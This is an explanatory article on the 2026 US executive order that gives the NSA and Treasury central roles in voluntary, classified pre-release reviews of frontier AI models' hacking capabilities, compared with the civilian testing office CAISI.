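# Intelligence and Finance Agencies as Overseers of Frontier AI Models, and the Conflict with Their Security Work

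## Which agencies review frontier AI models, and how did this begin?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the United States, a civilian testing office in the Commerce Department used to be mostly responsible for checking them before release. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave central roles to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and the Treasury, the US finance ministry.

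In a pre-release review, government staff give a model tasks and score the results before its developer releases it to other users. Reviewers could in principle test for anything, from political bias to advice on making pathogens, but the June order covers only cyber capabilities, meaning how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, was broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift from making AI safe in general to making it secure.

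### Why skill at finding flaws helps both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities in much the same way. They read the code, or feed odd inputs to the running program, until they notice a case the programmer did not foresee, which may crash the machine or let someone take control of it. A defender then writes a patch to correct the code, while an attacker writes an exploit, a program that triggers the flaw on purpose. Defenders often write exploits too, because that is the surest way to show that a flaw is real. It is therefore hard to build a model that is good at defensive work but useless to attackers.

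Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model depends largely on timing. If the people who maintain a program get the model first, they can repair it before attackers know where to look. If everyone gets the model on the same day, defenders have to write a patch and wait for every bank and hospital to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. This is the basic argument for reviewing models before release and for giving a few outside organisations early access.

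The argument gained a concrete example on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine. Anthropic has an interest in making its own product look formidable, but the maintainers of all three programs have since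 patched the flaws, so at least these cases don't depend on Anthropic's word alone.

### The agencies

Seven US bodies matter for what follows.

| Body | Where it sits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Military, and part of the intelligence community |
| Treasury | A cabinet department | Civilian, with one office in the intelligence community |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Civilian |
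| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Civilian |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | White House | Civilian |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Civilian |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Reports to the president | Civilian head of the intelligence community |

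The NSA breaks into foreign networks and intercepts messages to gather intelligence, and it helps defend the US government's military and classified systems. It appears in the June order under a "Secretary of War" because its parent department has also used the name "Department of War" since September 2025.

The Treasury manages the government's money, enforces financial sanctions and monitors the stability of the banking system. Its intelligence office analyses financial threats, such as the financing of terrorism.

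CISA defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend theirs. CISA and NIST, the government's standards institute, have usually led in reviewing serious software flaws and warning the industry about them, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) pointed out.

Before the June order, CAISI, the civilian testing office within NIST, examined frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has no power to stop a release. The June order requires the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, among other officials, but does not name CAISI.

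The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy across the government. It is a policy office, not a laboratory, and its influence comes from its place in the White House.

The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. It has no task under the June order, but it could still hold a model back because export rules, unlike voluntary reviews, are legally binding on companies.

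The DNI leads the intelligence community, the agencies that collect and analyse secret information, and advises the president on intelligence. The June order does not mention this office either. The office became involved in AI policy on 4 October 2026, when Trump chose the current director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new federal AI task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Treasury and defense secretaries are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be.

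### Two meanings of "civilian oversight"

The phrase "civilian oversight" has two meanings in this field. It can mean that the government supervises civilian technology, as when officials examine a product a private company has built for ordinary customers. It can also mean that civilians supervise the secret parts of government, as when elected politicians, judges and inspectors general check how spies and soldiers use their powers.

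The NSA judges commercial models under the June order, and the Senate and House intelligence committees are supposed to oversee the NSA. Either kind of oversight can work while the other fails. The NSA's reviewers might be very good at spotting dangerous models, but outsiders might still be unable to check whether they had treated a company fairly.

On the day of the signing, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). This is accurate, since the review is voluntary and aims only at models with advanced cyber capabilities. But "oversight" seems a fair name for the review of those models, because security agencies test them before their makers share them.

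### From Mythos to the June order

In April, instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon helped call an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks.

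The models' names are easy to confuse. When Trump signed the order, Mythos Preview was the only Mythos-class model Anthropic had announced. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released its first model of this class to the general public, Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In Fable 5, a weaker model answers sensitive questions about cybersecurity. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 that day, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners. References to "Mythos" in articles from April or May 2026 therefore mean Mythos Preview, and neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 can have prompted the order.

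By May the government was controlling access to Mythos Preview without any written procedure. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) summarised press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. The White House did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. It is hard to find a rule that would produce both decisions. An executive order promised at least a common procedure.

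Officials disagreed about how strict that procedure should be and who should run it. Some wanted mandatory vetting of all new models, while others wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, according to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a process like the licensing of new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted to stay in charge through CAISI, but the intelligence community wanted that role.

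Some companies seem to have preferred the intelligence agencies. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites one person familiar with the talks, who said that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence community to lead the reviews. This is a single anonymous source, but it is some evidence that the agencies did not simply force their role on a reluctant industry. There was less enthusiasm for the Treasury. One industry source told Axios it was unclear what expertise the department had in the area.

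The resulting draft leaked in full, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it. It would have let developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", meaning outside organisations that would get a model early to strengthen their defences. Participation was voluntary, and the draft already included a clause saying that the review section could not be read as authorising a licensing requirement. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that companies had done much of the explaining themselves in earlier government testing, but that the government now felt ready to test the models on its own.

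Trump was to sign on 21 May with technology executives present. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

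Most accounts attribute the delay to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in March but still had influence with the president. Sacks had taken part in a review of the draft that week, and officials believed he supported it. Then, according to Cai and colleagues' sources, he told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Sacks did not answer the reporters' request for comment, so these objections are second-hand. Other accounts add calls from Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, though Musk denied having stopped the order, according to the headline of The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Four people also told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not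 come at short notice.

Trump also faced pressure in the other direction from more than 60 political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, who had just urged him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system.

Trump signed the order in private twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, with the text barely changed. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable differences: the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce joined the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days of access. In both versions, the period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. This may be well before the model's public release, which O'Brien and others described as the end of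 the 30 days.

A source told Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* that Sacks had secured both the shorter period and the voluntary framework. The leaked draft shows that the framework was already voluntary before the signing fell through, so only the shorter period appears to date from after 21 May. Sacks may have won the voluntary framework earlier in the drafting. The delay seems to have gained the industry 60 days and little else. The NSA kept its authority to decide which models count, the part of the order that matters most for who oversees AI. Sacks praised the signed version and denied that it would create an equivalent of the drug regulator for AI.

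### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official US documents (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. Agencies have mostly complied, but in December some of their web pages still mixed the two terms (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Executive Order 14409 predates the change and uses "Artificial Intelligence" throughout, while Clayton's task force is officially named the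 "Super Intelligence Force".

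## How does the 2026 US review work, and who decides?

Section 3 of the June order sets out the entire review in fewer than 400 words. It gave officials 60 days to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers could hand over the models that score highest. The section leaves a lot open, including what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

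### Who builds the benchmark, and who uses it

A benchmark is a set of tasks that gives different models comparable scores. A typical cybersecurity task gives a model a program with a known vulnerability and checks whether the model can find the flaw and write a working exploit. Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process", so the tasks are secret. The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* cites a White House official as saying that the tests check whether a model can find vulnerabilities and break into outside networks.

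The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA director) and Homeland Security (through the CISA director) lead the work. They must consult ONCD, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the NIST director). Those consulted can comment on a draft, but the order gives them no veto.

The benchmark also needs a threshold, the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Fewer officials are involved at this step. The order leaves the determination to the NSA director, who must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and the director of CISA, and can bring in other Defense Department officials where appropriate.

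| Office | Building the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Designating a covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint leader | Decides |
| CISA | Joint leader | Advises |
| Treasury | Joint leader | No named role |
| ONCD | Advises | Advises |
| President's science adviser | Advises | Advises |
| NIST | Advises | No named role |

The Treasury secretary comes first in the list of leaders, but the NSA director has no duty to ask the Treasury about any particular model. The department also runs Gold Eagle, a separate clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The Congressional Research Service left the Treasury off its list of agencies responsible for the benchmark, which suggests that it is easy to lose track of who leads what. NIST, whose testing office examined models before the June order, can comment on the benchmark's design but has no named role in applying it.

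The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous because the sentence before it mentions only determining a threshold. Read literally, the order makes the NSA director responsible for setting the threshold but makes nobody responsible for applying it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets the director's job as deciding which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both, which is probably right in practice, since the order gives nobody else the final word on either.

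The Federation objects to this double role because no outside expert can catch a mistake if the person who sets a standard is also the only one who checks models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the NSA, the agency they were supposed to check, than of the companies.

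### Measuring skill instead of computing power

President Biden's AI order used a different kind of threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that such a threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the amount before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same skill from less computation, and extra training at the end that takes little computation can greatly change what a model can do.

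A threshold based on hacking skill is much closer to what the government is worried about, but nobody can be sure how well a model hacks until someone has tested it. De Mooy would keep the tests secret but publish the kinds of capability that trigger a designation, so that developers could reasonably guess in advance whether their model would be designated. That seems a sensible compromise, though a description general enough to publish might not settle the close cases, where developers most need an answer.

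Section 3(b) provides for government access to models that are already covered, but the usual way to find out whether a model should be covered is to run it. The order does not specify where the NSA gets its evidence for that decision. A developer might lend an early version or share its own test results, or the NSA might wait and test the model after release.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complains in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the order's text, but if a developer refuses all cooperation, the NSA will have little basis for labelling its model until the model is available to customers.

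### What a developer may offer, and for how long

Section 3(b) describes a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it if it is, and help choose the outside organisations that get early access. The section does not require them to do any of this. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure, how the government uses the model, and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks it).

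Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many reports mistakenly count the 30 days back from the public release, which can be months later. For example, an invented company, Northmoor, might plan to give its new model, Heron, to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 June. The government could then have access to Heron from 30 January until 1 March. Counting back from the public release would wrongly put the start of access at 2 May, two months after the banks and power companies got the model.

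The order allows "up to" 30 days, so Northmoor could offer a week and still comply. David Sacks, who had pushed for the shorter period, argued that 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible for a company that tests its models for a month anyway, but less so for one that wants to give its partners a model within days of finishing it.

The order assumes that partners will get the model before the public does. If a developer planned to release it directly to the public, the 30 days would have no obvious end point.

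### Who counts as a trusted partner

Developers and the government are to "collaborate" in selecting trusted partners, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Section 2 of the order suggests who might qualify. Under that section, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

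The order has no criteria beyond this and no way to settle disputes over who gets access. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August 2026, with no published eligibility rules. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors know what to look for, so access is commercially valuable. De Mooy calls the result an industrial policy without accountability. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would at least let a rejected utility see why.

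The closest real example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The public release followed on 9 July. The case is weak evidence of how partnerships that companies choose freely would work, because the voluntary framework was not yet ready and OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market.

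### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute new AI models. The clause governs only how that section of the order is interpreted, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that Defense One describes.

Section 5 leaves agencies with whatever powers other laws already give them. These include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought the voluntary review had become a licensing requirement therefore could not sue for a breach of section 3(c) alone, though it might have a case under another law.

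### Heron's path through the review

In December, Northmoor asks whether Heron is likely to be covered, which the order allows while a model is still under development. Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so Northmoor might get a detailed report, a bare yes or no, or nothing. Asking early helps with planning, but Heron is still in training and may be much better at hacking by January.

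In January, the NSA's testers put Heron above the threshold, while Northmoor's staff had put it below. Both groups could have reported their results honestly. Suppose the NSA gave Heron specialist tools and a hundred attempts at each task, while Northmoor gave it no tools and ten attempts. A skilled attacker would probably work more like the NSA's testers, but Northmoor may reply that the safeguards in the public version would stop most such attacks. **The order has no procedure for resolving a disagreement over results.** It doesn't require a joint retest or a neutral referee. The NSA director decides after hearing from the other officials, and doesn't have to hear from Northmoor or give reasons.

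Northmoor would like to appeal, but **the order provides no appeal**. De Mooy argues that developers should get a written explanation, with secrets removed, and the right to take the case to a different government authority, as companies can in aviation or drug regulation. An appeal would matter to Northmoor even if it never joins the programme. The label imposes no duties, but customers could treat it as a warning, and officials could cite it when they used some other power against the company.

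Northmoor decides to cooperate and gives the government access on 30 January. The testers then lose a week to a computer failure, and by the end of February they have done only half their work. **The order has no rule for an unfinished test.** Because the period is tied to Northmoor's own release plan, the natural reading is that Northmoor can go ahead on 1 March. The testers can ask for more time, but section 3 doesn't require Northmoor to agree.

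De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 episode left the same matters undefined, including when the review period starts and what justifies extending it. She proposes that developers be allowed to release a model when the period ends unless the government invokes a specific law to stop them. This would occasionally allow the release of a dangerous model because testers had not finished in time. The alternative is worse for developers, since a reviewer who could not find a problem could block a release by never finishing.

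Suppose instead that the testers finish on time and find that Heron can break into hospital networks without help. Section 3 has no pass mark, so Heron cannot formally fail. Officials might ask Northmoor to add safeguards, cut the list of partners or wait. If Northmoor refused, officials would need a different legal power to stop it.

Northmoor and officials could also disagree over the choice of partners. Northmoor proposes twenty companies, and officials want to remove a foreign-owned bank and add five small utilities. The order tells the two sides to collaborate, but that does little to resolve a dispute they have already tried and failed to settle together. After the banks and utilities get Heron on 1 March, section 3 calls for no further government step before the public release in June.

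In September, Northmoor trains Heron further on computer code and calls the result Heron 1.1. **The order does not define when a later version counts as a new model.** Counting every update might put Northmoor through a new review each time it fixed a minor fault, while counting none would let it submit a weak version and add the hacking skill later. A workable rule would probably require retesting only after a large change in capability, but someone has to decide what is large, and the company that made the change knows most about it. The order also has no process for removing a label, even if other models improve until Heron looks ordinary.

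### The framework completed in August

The order set a deadline of 1 August 2026 for the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the framework had been ready on time, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with those three and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it was unclear whether the version they discussed was final.

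The White House did not publish the framework and was still withholding key documents in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them.

Several of those people described the definition of a covered frontier model to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order, by contrast, refers only to cyber capabilities above a threshold. A model can be the best available and still be mediocre at hacking, or pose a national security risk unrelated to hacking. The secret benchmark may settle such cases, but the leaked accounts do not explain how the two definitions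 relate.

The vagueness may be partly deliberate. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argues in Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* that conventional regulation would be out of date within 48 hours, and that the government needs a "flexible, adaptable structure". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that some industry figures defended the framework on similar grounds, while others complained of having little guidance. A flexible rule is useful when the technology changes every month, but companies still need to know what it currently requires when they decide whether to submit a model.

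Other details concern how the review would run:

- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form. This makes the results more relevant to the version people will use, but it leaves less time to fix anything.
- The model would sit in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.
- Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. This does not transfer the NSA director's power to designate a model.

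Employees' access to the model would also be limited during the 30 days. The leaked wording does not make clear whose employees this covers, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If that is correct, the demand is serious, because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work and losing the best one for a month would be expensive. It would also involve the government while a company is using a powerful model that nobody outside has, a period that most proposals for AI regulation do not address.

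### Why open-weight models are outside

The largest known exclusion is for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The August framework covers only closed ones and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

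Excluding open models is hard to defend on security grounds. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and users can often train the safeguards away. The time before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the exclusion will be harder to justify if open models approach the hacking skill of the best closed ones.

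The administration has other aims, though. On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, Cairncross said he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. A practical argument for the exclusion is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to volunteer for an American review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. But this argument doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American open models.

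Nolan reports that some open-weight developers worry that being left out of the review will lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies are also unsure whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to, he reports. The exclusion may not last, as Mitchell's sources said officials were considering whether to include open models.

### Is the review running?

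The framework is complete, but the programme may not yet be working. In mid-August, Campus Technology reported that work on the testing standards was continuing and that the White House was still settling the roles of NIST and CISA. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and described many conversations with developers. He did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully running.

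Evidence that the government has a model also doesn't prove that the model was reviewed under the framework, because the NSA might be using it for its own work or testing it under an earlier arrangement. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but this was more than a week before the framework's deadline. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The safest conclusion is that the government tests some models before release, but it is unclear whether any has gone through the full sequence in section 3.

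### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has a wider remit than the June order. Trump said it would coordinate federal work on AI, keep the United States in the lead, and protect and improve American lives. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that he had not said what powers it would have.

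Ruberry names two heads of the force, while The News International counts four leaders. Vice President JD Vance is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. That is a much broader group than the companies that saw the August framework.

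The announcement gives little legal basis for the force. A president can ask senior officials to work together without any new law, but the resulting group has no more power over private companies than its members already had. The September order behind the force's name concerned terminology rather than powers. The White House presented the order together with an industry accord, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

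Its main announced task is its 120-day report on AI, which is due on 1 February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement.

The NSA director still decides whether a model is covered, because the announcement did not change that. But Clayton's influence has probably grown. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton leads, and the Treasury and defense secretaries, who sit on the force, also head two of the three departments in charge of the benchmark and the framework. They could use the force to agree on how to run the review, then carry out the plan through their own departments. Formally moving the designation to Clayton or a civilian agency would require changing the order.

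## Why ask the NSA rather than a civilian standards body?

The June order lets the NSA director decide which models are covered, but it doesn't explain why an intelligence agency should do this job. When Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, already had agreements with five developers. The case for the NSA rests on four claims: its staff know how real attacks work, have secret knowledge about adversaries, have clearances and secure networks, and must defend military systems against the same models. All four are at least partly true, but they are mostly reasons for the NSA to take part in the testing, and much weaker reasons for its director to make the final decision on which models are covered.

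Three weeks before the signing, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the NSA, "where our real computational brains are", must have access to the most capable hacking tools, and that "it would be insane not to do that", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). This is hard to dispute. If a company in San Francisco has built one of the best hacking tools in the world, the government's own hackers should see it before foreign ones do. But Himes was arguing for access, and the NSA already had access to at least one such tool, Mythos, which several people told Defense One it had been testing. He also said that the Commerce Department should have a role.

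### What the NSA brings to a test

A real intrusion has many more steps than a typical benchmark task. The attacker has to get in, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and avoid setting off alarms, often for weeks. People who carry out intrusions for a living know which steps are routine and which defeat most attackers, so they can tell whether a model has removed a serious obstacle or just sped up something easy. That knowledge is probably the best reason to involve the NSA in designing the benchmark.

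A tester needs skill at getting good work out of a model as well as skill at hacking, though. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview and other models. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, recounts that Mozilla stressed the importance of its harnesses, the software that steers a model and filters its output. With good harnesses, even older models had found many complex flaws. A brilliant hacker with a poor harness could therefore badly underrate a model. The NSA has AI specialists, but CAISI and the developers have this expertise too.

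The NSA's secret knowledge matters most when someone has to set the threshold. If a hostile government has spent two years failing to break into a certain type of power-station controller, a model that can do it in an afternoon is much more dangerous than its overall score suggests. The NSA may know about those failed attempts, but a civilian tester could not learn of them from public information. The agency may also know who is trying to steal a model. However, outsiders cannot easily check such knowledge, and intelligence about what an adversary can do is sometimes wrong.

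Clearances and secure networks seem to be the NSA's most practical advantage. A clearance lets a person see secret material, and the classified networks never connect to the public internet, which helps protect both the secret test and the company's model. But in May 2026, those networks could not run some of the models that most needed testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips had made it harder for the NSA and the CIA to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. Mythos was less affected because it could also run on older chips.

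The White House approved a request for $9 billion to buy chips and the facilities to house them, but Congress still had to consent. It also began moving another $800 million for faster purchases. Even with the money, officials expected a significant delay, because the data centres behind classified networks are physically separate and have stricter security rules. Agencies could use ordinary commercial computers in the meantime, but former officials warned that this might expose classified information, which could include the test questions of a secret benchmark. There was also a legal gap, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA. The agency may have solved some of these problems since then, but the order gave it the job within two weeks of that report, so its secure networks were then a weaker reason to choose it than they seemed.

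The NSA has good reason to want accurate results because it defends military systems, and its own networks may be harmed if its testers underestimate a model. But this duty also gives it a reason to err on the side of caution, since it would share the blame for a missed danger, while the developer would bear most of the harm from an unnecessary label. Defending military networks also does not obviously qualify the NSA to judge the risk to a hospital or a water company, whose defence is CISA's responsibility. The NSA needs to see the results to defend its systems, but it can get them without controlling the review.

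### What the civilian office already did

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing and research. The House Science Committee (2026) lists "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks among CAISI's tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary testing arrangements with the government under Biden (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That count is the office's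 own and doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was, but it does show that companies were willing to hand over their models to civilians.

Developers often gave CAISI non-public versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A normal model may refuse to write an exploit, which leaves the tester unsure whether it could. Testing without safeguards can settle this, which matters because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals.

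CAISI did not have to do all this with its own staff, because it convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, whose experts come from across the government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA. NIST added that the new agreements support testing in classified environments, which went further than the "unclassified evaluations" in Lutnick's instructions. NIST did not say in the announcement how many evaluations had taken place in such settings. CAISI seems to have permission to use other agencies' secure rooms rather than a large secret laboratory of its own.

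The civilian office also covers a broader range of risks. Uren points out that companies worry about models helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, which is not the NSA's field. This matters less while the order covers only cyber capabilities, but it would become much more important if the August framework's vague phrase "national security risks" came to include such weapons.

CAISI continued to work on the subject the order gave to the NSA. In July, it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes their finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks.

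### What could CAISI have borrowed?

The NSA can share most of its advantages with another agency. Its hackers could write test tasks for CAISI, and through TRAINS they were already in a position to help. Its analysts could brief civilians who have clearances. Its secure rooms could host a CAISI test if they had the right chips. CAISI would still run the evaluation and deal with the developer.

Some knowledge is harder to share because intelligence agencies guard their sources closely. The NSA might refuse to tell even a cleared colleague what it knows if the detail would reveal how it found out. As a partial remedy, the NSA could run the most sensitive part of the test itself and give CAISI the score. CAISI would then have to trust the score, but only for that part.

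CAISI also couldn't rely on borrowed staff in a crisis. If a foreign government attacked American networks in the middle of a review, the NSA would probably want its best hackers back, and CAISI could do little to stop it. An agency that owns the review has less of this problem because it can assign staff to it permanently. This is a good reason to give the NSA its own testing team, but a weak argument against CAISI running the rest of the review, since AI specialists from Commerce could work alongside that team.

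### The contest with Commerce

Officials had argued about this for weeks before the signing. *The Washington Post* reported on 11 May that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", which soon became its usual name (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku).

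The plan came from ONCD, the White House cyber policy office, which wanted a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that CAISI had already built a robust evaluation system and hired AI experts with advanced degrees, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which relays the *Post*'s report. The intelligence agencies could reply that they also had AI and cybersecurity experts, and the *Post* expected them to examine security risks more closely than Commerce, whose main concern was keeping American companies competitive.

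The dispute was also about how much power the reviewers should have. One anonymous source told the *Post* that some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere thought testing "needs to be mandatory". If that view was common, the choice of agency could affect how long testing stayed voluntary. But this is a single account of an internal debate, and the signed order kept testing voluntary.

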